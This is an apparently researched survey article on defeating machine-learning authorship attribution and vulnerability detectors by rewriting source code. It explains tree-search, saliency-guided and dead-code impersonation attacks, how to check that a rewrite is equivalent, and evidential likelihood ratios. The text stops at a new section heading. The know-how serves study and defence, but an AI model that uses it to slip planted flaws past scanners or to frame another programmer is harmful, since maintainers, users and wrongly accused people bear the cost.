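# Evading machine-learning vulnerability detectors and code authorship attribution by rewriting programs

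## The two security tasks and what an evading rewrite must preserve

Learned code analysis uses machine-learning models to draw conclusions about a program from its source code, and two of its uses bear on security. *Authorship attribution* uses the style of a piece of code to identify the programmer who wrote it, usually from a fixed list of candidates. A *learned vulnerability detector* predicts whether source code contains a security flaw, such as a write past the end of a buffer. Both predictions depend on the program's text, which programmers can change in many ways without changing what the program does. Anyone who would benefit from a wrong prediction can look for a change that produces one.

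### Naming the author

*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) separates attribution from verification, the task of deciding only whether a claimed author wrote the code. The 47 studies it maps focus strongly on "closed-world" attribution, where the model must pick an author from a list that includes the true one, and rely heavily on a few datasets. Attacks usually target two closed-world attribution systems.

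Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, built the older one from solutions to Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest. All entrants in a round solve the same problems, so the model has to distinguish people by style rather than by what their programs do. The system computes three kinds of numeric features from each file. Layout features record spacing habits, such as tabs against spaces. Lexical features count words, keywords and comments, and include averages such as parameters per function. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser builds from the code. The most informative of these are counts of adjacent nodes, such as a return statement directly inside an if.

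With 250 authors and nine files each, this produced about 120,000 features. The researchers kept only those that individually reduced uncertainty about the author, as measured by information gain, IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M), where H is Shannon entropy, A the author and M the feature. This left 928 features, 44% of them syntactic and 1% layout. A random forest of 300 decision trees then predicted the author by majority vote, with the share of votes serving as a confidence score. Each tree learned from a random resample of the files and considered a small random subset of features at each split. Accuracy was 95% when all 250 authors had solved the same nine problems, 98% when the problems differed, and 92.83% for 1,600 authors (94% in the paper's abstract).

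In 2018 Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, dropped the syntax tree. Their system looks only at runs of one, two or three words and weights each term t in a file d by

TF-IDF(t, d) = TF(t, d) × (log(N / DF(t)) + 1),

where TF is how often the term occurs in the file, N the number of files and DF the number of files that contain the term. A word that one programmer uses constantly and few others use at all gets a high weight. The 2,500 most frequent terms go through three recurrent layers, which are neural-network layers designed for sequences, and three ordinary ones, and come out as 800 numbers. Another 300-tree random forest makes the final choice, because the network alone reached only 86.2% on 1,000 programmers. The combination identified 8,903 C++ programmers with 92.3% accuracy. When Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019),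 in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, rebuilt both systems in order to attack them, they listed the classifier of this one simply as a recurrent network, so results against their copy may not hold exactly for the original.

Some people have good reason to evade authorship attribution. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention an Iranian programmer sentenced to death in 2012 over photo-sharing software that pornographic sites had used, and employees who want to hide side projects from their employer. Attribution might also help an investigator who finds source code on a breached machine or a teacher who suspects ghostwritten coursework. In those cases, the evader is the intruder or the cheating student. A malware developer could also imitate a colleague's style so that the colleague takes the blame.

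Naming the wrong author can put an innocent person under suspicion, whereas failing to find the author only leaves the investigation where it was. A closed-world model risks the more serious error because it always outputs a name. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried rejecting any answer with less than 15% of the votes. This rejected all 420 files by 30 programmers who were not on the list. However, the highest vote share among those files was 14.7%, just below the threshold, even though nobody in the test was trying to exceed it.

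### Predicting flaws

Vulnerability detectors differ more from one another. Many are classifiers trained on functions labeled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A common training set, Devign, holds 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects. Risse and Böhme (2023) put the accuracy of such classifiers at up to 70% in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. That is modest, since 54% of the Devign functions are non-vulnerable and a model that always gave that answer would be right about 54% of the time. The classifiers also differ in the unit of code they analyze. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared three that judge whole functions with one that judges slices, small groups of statements linked by meaning, in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*.

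A prompted language model doesn't need its own labelled training set. A user gives a general-purpose model the code, asks whether it contains a flaw, and gets an answer in words, often with a reason. The model's input includes the code's comments and variable names, and the wording of the question can also affect the answer.

An agent is a language model with tools that let it open other files, compile the program, run it and observe its behavior. It can support a vulnerability report with a *proof-of-concept input*, which shows that the vulnerability is real by triggering it. If a rewrite keeps the flaw reachable, the agent can still find such an input, though the rewrite may lead it to search in the wrong place.

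The most obvious person to evade a detector is someone passing off flawed code, such as a contributor who plants a weakness in an open-source project or a supplier whose product has to pass a scan. If the detector misses the vulnerability, the code ships and whoever finds the flaw can exploit it. False alarms take up the time of the people who check them. Li and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 7.0% for one detector before any attack, or 700 alarms for every 10,000 sound pieces of code. They also treat it as an attack when someone rewrites harmless code so that the detector flags it. The benefit to the attacker is less obvious, but a team that has checked enough false alarms may stop reading them.

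### Rewrites and attacks

A *semantics-preserving transformation* is a rewrite that changes a program's text or structure but not its behaviour. This fragment of C adds up a list of prices:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total += price[i];
}
```

So does this one:

```c
int total = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    total += price[i];
    i++;
}
```

The two versions compute the same total, although their syntax trees and word counts differ. Even this small change can break a program. In the second version, the variable `i` stays in scope after the loop, so it can collide with another `i` in the same block. If the loop body contained a `continue` statement, which jumps to the next iteration, the naive rewrite would skip `i++` and might never finish.

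An *untargeted attack* rewrites a program to make the model give any wrong answer, such as naming any other author. *Impersonation* is a targeted attack that makes the model name one chosen other author. It is harder because the attacker has to imitate a particular style rather than just disguise the original one. For a detector with two possible answers, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

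Most of the attacks assume *black-box access*, meaning the attacker can query the model and see its answers or scores, but not its internals. Scores are much more useful than answers alone, because they show whether an edit has helped before the answer changes. An attacker with no access to the model can train a substitute on public code, find a rewrite that fools the substitute, and hope that it also fools the real model. An adversarial rewrite is said to *transfer* when it fools a model other than the one it was found on.

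The *attack success rate* is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 files correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 450 of those 900, the attack success rate is 50%, while accuracy falls from 90% to 45%.

### Why evasion becomes a search

A model does not compute on source code directly. A feature map φ first turns a program x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the model scores the list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the attacker's goal in terms of those scores. If h_i is the score for class i and t is the class the attacker wants, the quantity to push down is

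f_t(φ(x)) = max over i ≠ t of h_i(φ(x)) − h_t(φ(x)).

The model outputs t when this value is negative. An attacker who knows an image classifier's internals can compute how to change each pixel to lower the value, and can then make those changes because almost any grid of pixel values is an image.

An attacker may know which feature values would fool the model and still have no program with those values, because feature maps for code generally have no inverse. Different programs can share the same features, and many combinations of features match no program. Quiring and colleagues, for example, point to vectors that would require a syntax tree the language forbids. Edits are also discrete, so an attacker can change a for loop to a while loop but cannot make a change halfway between them.

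A single edit changes many features at once. Moving a variable declaration down a few lines, for example, changes word frequencies and several parts of the syntax tree. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted changes *side-effect features*, and some of them may push the score in the wrong direction. Quiring and colleagues' attack added, removed or changed fewer than five lines in most of the files it disguised, yet it typically altered about half of the features used by the Caliskan system.

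So the attacker has to try edits and see. Trying them one at a time and keeping the best is often not enough, because a single edit may leave the score where it was, and the useful thing is a combination. Quiring and colleagues had 36 transformations and built sequences of up to five. The number of such sequences is

36 + 36² + 36³ + 36⁴ + 36⁵ = 62,193,780.

At one query per second, trying all these sequences on one file would take almost two years, and a sixth step would add another 2.2 billion sequences. The count is only a rough guide to the number of possible rewrites. Some transformations do not apply to a given file and some orders lead to the same program, but a transformation may also apply in several places, which increases the number. Either way, the attacker needs a *transformation search*, an algorithm that tries sequences of rewrites and uses the model's outputs to choose the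 next ones.

The attacker also cannot use just any rewrite. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify: the available transformations, the behaviour to preserve, how plausible the code must look to a human reader, and the ordinary preprocessing it must survive, such as a formatter that standardises spacing or a pass that deletes unused code. The plausibility requirement rules out heavy obfuscation when people will review the code. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the code of 20 programmers through Tigress, a tool that can turn functions into bytecode with its own interpreter, and attribution accuracy fell from 95.91% to 67.22%. The output was unreadable and ran nine times slower, which may suit a malware author but would not be acceptable to open-source maintainers.

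### When two programs count as the same

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) traces this to Rice's theorem of 1953. For any program P, let Q be a program that runs P, ignores the result and returns 0, and let R be a program that simply returns 0. Q and R are equivalent exactly when P finishes on every input. A general equivalence checker could therefore be used to decide which programs always finish, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out.

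The theorem leaves room for proofs about particular pairs, and for rewrites whose designer can argue once and for all that they are safe. Quiring and colleagues took the second route and aimed for transformations "as semantics-preserving as possible". How well does this work? Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 published transformations from four research projects, that of Quiring and colleagues among them, applied them to Devign functions and read up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the meaning of the code. Some of those errors may come from the move to new material, since a tool written for short contest programs now had to handle functions cut out of large C projects. Still, the label "semantics-preserving" on a published tool is weak evidence by itself, and researchers need to check the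 output. These are the usual checks, from weakest to strongest except for the last, which answers a different question:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text obeys the grammar | Undeclared names, wrong types, all behaviour |
| Compiling | Names and types fit together | All behaviour when the program runs |
| Passing tests | Expected results on a few chosen inputs | Every other input |
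| Matching outputs under fuzzing | Equal outputs on many generated inputs | Rare inputs, and effects other than output |
| Replaying a proof-of-concept input | The known flaw still triggers | The rest of the program's behaviour |

Passing tests is the popular way to check that a rewrite preserves behaviour, but as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out, it shows identical behaviour only on the tested inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often tests miss a change. Six language models rewrote Python programs to make them faster or simpler, and the researchers ran the old and new versions on the same 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 gave a different output at least once, and 202 of those, or 21.65%, had passed every existing test.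 More tests did not help much, as the dataset with about 21 tests per problem missed slightly more than the one with about eight. Language models rewriting freely probably break code more often than fixed rules do, so the count of 933 is weak evidence of how often transformation tools break code. The 21.65% measures how often the tests missed a known change, and it is a minimum because fuzzing also misses some changes.

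Fuzzing is more likely to miss a difference between two programs when fewer inputs trigger it. If the programs disagree on a share δ of inputs, then m random tests all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m, as *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) derives. With 2,000 tests, that probability is about two in a billion if the difference affects one input in 100, and 99.8% if it affects one in a million. The paper argues that a few hundred tests are enough because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. That may be reasonable for ordinary bugs, but security flaws often appear only on inputs that nobody would send by accident, and the argument fails for those flaws.

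A formal proof of equivalence, where one can be obtained, would be stronger evidence than any check in the table. A language model's judgment that the rewrite is equivalent is no substitute for a proof. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models accepted 27 of 411 proof steps that an automatic solver had refuted.

### The flaw has to survive as well

When the target is a vulnerability detector, the rewrite must preserve the original vulnerability as well as the program's ordinary behaviour, and Li and colleagues require both. If a rewrite happens to repair the flaw, a detector that answers "not vulnerable" is right, but a careless experiment would count it as fooled.

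The usual checks that a rewrite preserves a program's behavior use normal inputs, so they can miss changes to a vulnerability that only unusual inputs trigger. Two of the transformations that Quiring and colleagues used for attribution illustrate the problem. One widens a variable from int to long, which changes nothing on everyday inputs but can remove an integer overflow. Another replaces a C++ string, which grows as needed, with an array of 1,000 characters. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly equivalent. Under the C++ rules of the time, a longer input would run past the end of the array, so the rewrite can add a vulnerability. These changes matter little when the task is to identify who wrote a contest entry, but they would corrupt the labels in a test of a vulnerability detector.

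Risse and Böhme call a transformation semantics-preserving with respect to a dataset if it leaves every vulnerability label unchanged. A rewrite could meet this definition by leaving a program's flaw in place while breaking its output, so a careful study would also check that the program's behaviour is unchanged.

Checking by hand that a rewrite preserves the flaw is slow. Li and colleagues marked the vulnerable lines, traced them through the transformation and had experts examine 200 randomly chosen programs. All 200 kept their vulnerabilities, but the work took about 105 hours, or roughly half an hour per program. At that pace, checking one variant of each of the 6,803 programs in their collection would take about 3,600 hours. Replaying a proof-of-concept input is much faster and its result is harder to dispute, but it requires a program that runs and an input known to trigger the flaw,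 and a dataset of isolated functions provides neither. A failed replay is also ambiguous, because the flaw may be gone or may need a slightly different input to trigger it.

### Average case and worst case

Even if all the rewrites are valid, there are two ways to measure a model's robustness. Average-case robustness is the chance that the model is right about a typical file after a typical rewrite. A *fixed-rewrite test* measures this by applying preset or random rewrites without looking at the model's answers. Risse and Böhme, for example, apply each of their transformations to the whole test set, record the change in score, and average over the transformations. Worst-case robustness is the share of files on which the model stays right under every permitted rewrite.

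Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If each of ten rewrites fools a model on a different tenth of the files, average accuracy is 90%, but worst-case accuracy is zero because every file has one rewrite that works. Average accuracy is the relevant measure when code varies for innocent reasons, such as a new formatter or a colleague who prefers while loops. An attacker with unlimited queries can try rewrites until one works, so worst-case accuracy matters more there. Adversarial training, which also trains the model on rewritten examples to make it resist them, can improve average accuracy on familiar rewrites while leaving an unfamiliar one just as effective.

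Measuring the worst case would require trying every permitted rewrite, which is impossible, so researchers report the results of their own attacks. Some report *complete resistance*, the share of correctly detected vulnerabilities that stay detected under every attack tested. Adding a better search or another transformation to the tests can lower this share but cannot raise it.

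## Search attacks on authorship attribution

In 2019, Quiring and colleagues published the first automatic attack on source-code authorship attribution. Earlier research had shown that programmers could mislead an attribution model by editing code by hand. The attack instead searches automatically for code transformations that mislead the model. The attacker has black-box access to the model and can see its score for every candidate author.

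Write f(x) for the author the model names for a program x, and T(x) for the program after a sequence of transformations. The attacker looks for a short sequence such that

f(T(x)) = y*,

where y* is the author the attacker wants to impersonate or, in an untargeted attack, anyone except the real author. A short sequence gives a reader less to notice.

Quiring and colleagues did not let their attack add junk code, use syntax that no ordinary programmer would write, or change the layout. Layout would have been an easy target. A random forest trained only on layout features identified 27.5% of the programmers, and running a standard code formatter cut this to 4.5%.

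### The transformations

The 36 transformations fall into five families. They use Clang, a compiler front end for C and C++, and rely on the program's abstract syntax tree. Where needed, they also use three other representations of the program. A control-flow graph records the order in which statements can run, use-define chains connect each use of a variable to the statements that may have set its value, and a declaration-reference map links each variable's declaration to every place that mentions the variable. The last column gives each family's share of the transformations in successful impersonations, first for the Caliskan system and then for the Abuhamad system.

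| Family | Number | Example | Representations | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Move a block of code into a new function | Syntax tree, control flow, use-define chains | 8.4% / 9.7% |
| Declaration | 14 | Change a `float` variable to `double` | Syntax tree, declaration map | 14.1% / 17.9% |
| API | 9 | Print with `printf` instead of `cout` | Syntax tree, control flow, declaration map | 29.9% / 19.6% |
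| Template | 4 | Rename variables to names the target uses | Syntax tree, declaration map | 38.4% / 48.0% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove optional braces | Syntax tree | 9.2% / 4.8% |

The extra representations matter because an edit in one place often depends on code somewhere else. Take a C++ program that prints a price:

```cpp
cout << fixed << setprecision(2);
// other code
cout << total << "\n";
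```

The C-style version of the last line is:

```cpp
printf("%.2f\n", total);
```

To write `%.2f`, the transformer uses the syntax tree to determine that `total` is a floating-point number. It also searches the control-flow graph for the last `setprecision` that ran, which sets the output to two decimals. If it missed that statement and wrote `%f`, the program would print six decimals instead of two.

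Moving code into a new function is riskier. The transformer has to pass in every outside variable that the block uses and pass any changes to them back to the caller. A `return` inside the block would exit only the new function, so the transformer also has to make the caller return.

The template transformations copy habits from a sample of the target's code, such as variable names, type abbreviations and included libraries. Without a sample, they use names like `i` and `j` and declarations that were common in the 2016 contest. The attacks used this family more than any other against both systems. It also comes closest to breaking the rule against junk code, because it can add libraries and global declarations that the program doesn't need.

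### How the tree search works

Quiring and colleagues chose the transformations with Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The original file is the root of a tree, each branch is a transformation, and each node is the version of the program that results. Every node stores a visit count and a list of the scores that the search has seen at or below it. For an impersonation, the relevant score is the target author's. The search repeats four steps and then makes a move:

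1. **Selection.** The algorithm starts at the root and moves down from child to child until it reaches a node that it has not yet selected or that has no children. It alternates between three rules for picking a child: highest average score, fewest visits and largest standard deviation in scores. The average favours edits that already look good, while the other two rules send the search to parts of the tree it knows less about.
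2. **Simulation.** From the selected node, it generates a batch of random sequences of up to five transformations. It applies each sequence and asks the model to score the resulting program. A search for a board game may have to play to the end to find out who wins, but here the model scores unfinished attempts too.
3. **Expansion.** It adds the new sequences to the tree as nodes. Sequences that begin with the same transformation share a node.
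4. **Backpropagation.** It adds each sequence's final score to every node on the path back to the root and raises their visit counts by one.
5. **Choice of move.** After a fixed number of repetitions, the root's child with the highest average score becomes the new root, and the search starts again from there.

The attack ends when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, when the attack reaches the maximum number of moves, or when several moves in a row bring no improvement.

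### Why hill climbing fails

Hill climbing is a simpler search that tries each edit on its own, keeps the best one, and repeats until no edit improves the score. In an invented example of how it gets stuck, author A wants a file to pass as B's and can make three edits: change a `for` loop to a `while` loop, replace `cout` with `printf`, or add a type abbreviation with `typedef`. The model is a random forest, and votes that don't go to A or B go to other authors.

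| Edits | Votes for A | Votes for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 30% | A |
| While | 55% | 30% | A |
| Printf | 57% | 26% | A |
| Typedef | 52% | 33% | A |
| While and typedef | 53% | 32% | A |
| Printf and typedef | 56% | 29% | A |
| While and printf | 27% | 58% | B |

A forest can behave like this because its trees test features in sequence. Many of them might test for while loops and then, further down the same branch, for `printf`, so they vote for B only when a file has both.

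Hill climbing first adds the `typedef`, which gives B a 33% share, the highest any single edit can reach. After that, the while loop would lower B's share to 32% and `printf` would lower it to 29%, so the search stops with the file still attributed to A.

In one possible run of tree search, limited here to two edits per sequence, the first batch contains the three single edits, which score 33, 30 and 26. The algorithm next selects the node with the highest average, `typedef`. The two sequences that continue from it score 32 and 29, which lowers its average to (33 + 32 + 29) / 3 = 31.3. The algorithm then selects by fewest visits. The `while` and `printf` nodes have one visit each, and it happens to pick `while`. Adding `typedef` to that edit scores 32, and adding `printf` scores 58. The model now attributes the program to B, so the attack can stop.

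If 58% had not been enough, the attack would have chosen the while loop as its first move, because that node's average is now (30 + 32 + 58) / 3 = 40, the highest of the three. The while loop on its own did not raise B's share, so hill climbing would not have chosen it.

With 36 transformations instead of three, a random two-step sequence contains a particular pair only about once in 648 tries, so a real search depends on good guidance and several ways to succeed. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested another set of transformations in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers*, and their results suggest how much the guidance contributes. Applying transformations at random to 100 files misled the model 12.64% of the time, and applying all the available transformations raised this to 22.46%. Their guided attack reached 80.80% on a larger set of files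 when it could use the model's scores.

### What the attack achieved

Quiring and colleagues collected C++ solutions from the 2017 Google Code Jam by 204 authors who had solved the same eight problems. This gave 1,632 files with an average of 74 lines. They tested each attribution system on each problem in turn, after training it on the other seven. This prevents a model from recognising an author by something specific to one problem. They also formatted all the files and expanded macros, the shorthand that many contestants define to save typing.

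| | Caliskan system | Abuhamad system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Untargeted attack success | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Impersonation, with two files by the target | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Impersonation, without them | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The untargeted attack, tried only on files that the model had attributed correctly, reduced both systems' accuracy to about 1%. It usually changed fewer than five lines. Against the Caliskan system, adding a few include statements was sometimes enough to cause a misattribution.

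For impersonation, the researchers drew 20 authors at random and had each imitate each of the others on all eight problems, giving 380 pairs and 3,040 attempts. Most successful attempts changed no more than ten lines. Sample files helped more against the Abuhamad system, which uses only words, because a target's favourite names are hard to guess but easy to copy from a sample.

For the Caliskan system, two of the 20 authors were harder to imitate than the rest, yet 68% and 79% of the other developers could still pass as them on at least one problem. One successful imitation of such an author needed four edits: adding a `typedef` for `double`, turning a for loop into a while loop, moving a variable declaration out of a loop header and replacing `cout` with `printf`. The attacker never saw the target's own solution to that problem.

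Quiring and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot query the real model. They trained the Caliskan system on three files per author and a substitute on three different files per author. The search ran against the substitute, collected several successes instead of stopping at the first, and kept the one with the highest score. Of the files that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the real model, and the overall impersonation rate was 52%. Together, these figures imply that about two-thirds of attempts fooled the substitute. This attacker still knows a lot because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the substitute had the same features and architecture as the model under attack and covered the same list of programmers.

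The edits were also hard to spot, as 15 human readers did only slightly better than chance at telling modified files from originals. The attack code and dataset have been publicly available in Quiring, Maier and Rieck's repository, *Source Code Imitator*, since publication.

### What a match is worth as evidence

When the Caliskan system names B as the author of a file, the usual measure of how strongly this supports the claim that B wrote it is a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the match if B wrote the file, divided by its probability if someone else did. Quiring and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

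If B wrote the file, the system names B with probability 0.904. If an unrelated author wrote it, the system is wrong with probability 0.096, and there are 203 wrong names it could give. If the errors spread evenly over those names, the ratio is

0.904 / (0.096 / 203) ≈ 1,900.

The match therefore favours B over an unrelated author by about 1,900 to 1. If the alternative is instead an author who was imitating B, with two of B's files and access to the model's scores, the ratio is

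0.904 / 0.773 ≈ 1.2.

An investigator who at first thought B and the imitator equally likely to have written the file should now give B a probability of about 54%. For the Abuhamad system, the ratios are about 1,500 and 1.1.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. Errors probably don't spread evenly, because a model is more likely to confuse people with similar styles, so the ratio against some unrelated authors would be well below 1,900. The calculation also applies an impersonation rate from 20 authors to all 204, and it assumes that the file under investigation is another contest entry by somebody on the list.

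In most cases, an investigator doesn't know whether there was an imitator. Let q be the probability that, if B did not write the file, its real author was imitating B. The ratio becomes

0.904 / (0.773q + 0.00047(1 − q)).

This ratio is about 110 to 1 when q is 1% and about 12 to 1 when q is 10%, so even a small chance of imitation removes most of the evidential value. Testing the model on honest code doesn't measure q, which depends on who had a motive to frame B and who could run the attack.

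A failure to match is also weaker evidence when an attack is possible. Without an attack, the system fails to name the true author 9.6% of the time, so it is about 10 times as likely to name someone other than A if A didn't write the file as if A did. If A could have run the untargeted attack, that result would be nearly certain whether or not A wrote the file, so it would be almost no evidence in A's favour.

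### Attacks with other designs

The attack by Quiring and colleagues needs the model's score for each author, which a service could withhold. Liu and colleagues designed their attack, SCAD, for a model that returns only an author's name. The attacker trains a substitute model on public code, and the substitute need not resemble the real model. The substitute's features are paths through the syntax tree that begin at a word, so it can distinguish an `int` that declares a function from an `int` that declares a variable.

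Because the attackers own the substitute, they can calculate how its outputs respond to each feature. If F_t is the target author's score and x_i a feature, the saliency of increasing x_i is

S⁺ = (∂F_t / ∂x_i) × |Σ over j ≠ t of ∂F_j / ∂x_i|

when the increase would raise the target's score and lower the combined score of everyone else. Otherwise it is zero. A matching formula covers decreases. Each of SCAD's 37 transformation rules changes many features, so the attack adds up the saliencies of all the features that a rule would change, applies the rule with the highest total and asks the real model for a name. If the name is still right, it repeats the process.

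This is a greedy search, like the one that got stuck in the invented example. It probably works better here because a neural network's outputs change smoothly. An edit that changes no votes in a random forest can still slightly change the substitute network's output.

Liu and colleagues tested SCAD against six attribution models with 1,600 programmers each. They varied the overlap between the programmers covered by the substitute model and those covered by the real one from 10% to 100%. The misclassification rate was above 30% in every setting and passed 60% for untargeted attacks, and more overlap made the attack stronger. Hiding the scores therefore helps the defender, but the remaining failure rates would be unacceptable in an investigation.

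Liu and colleagues also re-ran the tree search and got lower success rates than the original paper. Against the Caliskan system with 204 programmers and visible scores, it succeeded in 88.79% of untargeted and 71.25% of targeted attacks, close to SCAD's 90.13% and 70.59%. With 1,600 programmers, its rates fell to 75.34% and 55.10%, while SCAD reached 80.80% and 64.66%. Part of the gap between the two papers may come from the training data, since Liu and colleagues used four files per author instead of seven. The time allowed for the search also matters. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's attack than their own, so the re-run may understate what the tree search can do, but the original 99% may also depend on favourable settings.

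In *SHIELD*, Abuhamad, Jung and colleagues (2023) left the original statements unchanged and added code that never runs. They generated random declarations, loops and functions, and used the model's scores to improve them. They attacked six systems, including versions of the two that Quiring and colleagues had used, on contest code by 200 programmers. The misidentification rate rose above 98.5% for all six. Unlike an attack success rate, this figure includes files that the models already got wrong, which were 5% to 16% of the total. Adding two lines raised the rate above 92%.

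Impersonation by this method worked in 67% to 78% of attempts without samples of the target's code and in 77% to 82% with two samples. Abuhamad and colleagues compared their attack, SHIELD, with the tree search on a group of 20 programmers, allowing each attack 20 queries. Both succeeded in more than 97% of untargeted attempts, so a cap on queries would have to be very low to stop someone who only wants to hide. For impersonation, SHIELD did better without samples and the tree search did better with them.

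A defender can remove added code. Compilers already find functions that nothing calls, and an attribution tool could delete them before it extracts any features. Abuhamad and colleagues anticipate this and run the modified code through Stunnix, a commercial obfuscator that scrambles names. Impersonation still worked more than half the time against models trained on scrambled code. But scrambling names doesn't hide that a function is never called, and a human reviewer would reject the scrambled code. The tree search's edits are harder to undo because they are part of the working program.

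Running a search for every file is slow. *Untargeted Code Authorship Evasion with Seq2Seq Transformation* (2023) describes SCAE, which trains a code-translation model on the output of the tree search so it can produce a disguised program directly. This cut processing time by 68%, with an evasion rate of up to 95.77% and a transformation success rate of 85%. According to its code repository, *SCAE*, the approach is limited when the attacker wants to imitate a particular person. A learned translator also has no fixed rules to preserve the program's behaviour, so somebody has to check each output.

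General-purpose language models could make disguise even easier, since the user only has to ask for a rewrite, but the evidence is limited. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten Java samples with various prompts, producing 160 outputs. They reported difficulty keeping the code working. Their classifier had also learned to recognise repositories rather than individual programmers, so a wrong answer shows that the code no longer resembles its project but provides little evidence about any programmer's style.

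### Contest code and closed lists

All the main attack experiments above used programs from the Google Code Jam contest, which suits this research because each file has one author and there are test inputs for checking the output. Quiring and colleagues confirmed that every transformed program still gave the same output on the contest's test file, and Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of check. For a program that reads numbers and prints an answer, matching output is reasonable evidence that the rewrite preserved its behavior. It is much weaker evidence for software that handles files, networks or hostile input. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that some of the functions they exchange behave differently in corner cases, such as when memory runs out.

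It isn't clear whether real projects would be easier or harder to attack. A large file offers more places to edit, but also more ways to break the program. Attribution is also less reliable on real projects, which may make the attacker's task easier. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) reports that, in earlier studies, models with high accuracy on contest code did much worse on small fragments and realistic project histories.

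Accuracy can fall even on contest code. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the same two systems for 30 authors who wrote in C, after removing comments and layout. Before any attack, the Caliskan system was 68.8% accurate and the Abuhamad system 75.4%. By the earlier calculation, a match from the Caliskan system would favour the named author over an unrelated one by only 64 to 1.

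A closed list of candidates also helps the attacker, because the model must pick someone on it. Quiring and colleagues count an impersonation as successful if the target ranks first, however narrow the lead. A tool that gives no answer when its confidence is low would reject some of these files, but not necessarily most of them. In SHIELD's tests with 200 programmers, the untargeted attack lowered the Caliskan system's average confidence from 72.9% to 52.5%, still far above the 15% threshold that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had tried.

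Liu and colleagues tested models that could label a program's author "unknown". It was easier to make the models attribute an outsider's code to a listed author, which is the worse error for an investigator, than to make them label a listed author's code "unknown".

Verification checks whether two samples share an author, so it doesn't need a closed list of candidates. Ravich and Fire collected 398,505 changes to the Linux kernel by 4,474 developers, then trained a verification model on changes by some of these developers and tested it on changes by others. Its ROC AUC was 0.93, which means that a random pair by the same author looked more alike to the model than a random pair by different authors 93% of the time. Much of that score came from the messages developers write to describe their changes, which an impostor can also imitate. The tests used artificially swapped authors and past incidents,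 not changes searched for to fool this model, so its resistance to a search attack is unknown.

### Why evasion is not anonymity

A programmer may still be identified after fooling one model, because the true author could rank second and an investigator can look at the whole ranking. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not provide anonymity, which would require a group of people who all look equally likely to have written the code.

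Horlboge and colleagues use an uncertainty score to measure how well a program's author is hidden. They take the model's score for the true author and the four other scores closest to it, and subtract the gap between the highest and lowest of the five from 1. A result near 1 means that the author blends in with at least four others. They compared an adapted version of the tree-search attack, which pushes a file towards whichever wrong author is convenient, with simple normalisation, which makes everybody's code look more alike by giving it the same kinds of names, types and control structures. Against the Abuhamad system, the attack reduced accuracy to 5.0%, compared with 14.6% for normalisation. But normalisation hid the authors better, with an uncertainty score of 0.858 compared with 0.807 for the attack.

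The protection also depends on the investigator not knowing about it. Style imitation cut the Caliskan system's accuracy on the 30 C programmers from 68.8% to 11.7%. After Horlboge and colleagues retrained the system on both the original and the imitated versions of each author's code, its accuracy returned to 68.8% on a test set that also contained both versions. The Abuhamad system recovered only partly, to 56.3%. Later attributors such as *RoPGen* (2022) are trained to resist these attacks. Because published code stays available, a disguise also has to withstand attributors developed after the code is published.

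The retrained models could use clues that the transformations had left intact. The attack keeps the text inside strings, any libraries the program needs, most function calls and the overall organisation of the code.

Horlboge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove every clue to authorship for all programs and all possible attribution methods. Suppose such an anonymiser existed, and two authors wrote equivalent programs. If the anonymised versions differed, some attribution method could use the difference to tell the authors apart. The anonymiser would therefore have to turn all equivalent programs into the same text. Comparing anonymised versions would then show whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can decide in general.

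The proof does not rule out protection against a known model. Horlboge and colleagues started with Tigress, the strongest obfuscator they tested. Because they had access to both attribution models, they could find the clues that the retrained models still used and remove them one group at a time. After another round of retraining, accuracy was 7.1% for the Caliskan system and 5.8% for the Abuhamad system, compared with 3.3% for guessing among 30 authors.

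## Search attacks on trained vulnerability classifiers

An attacker trying to get flawed code through a scan benefits only if the rewrite changes the classifier's label from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable".

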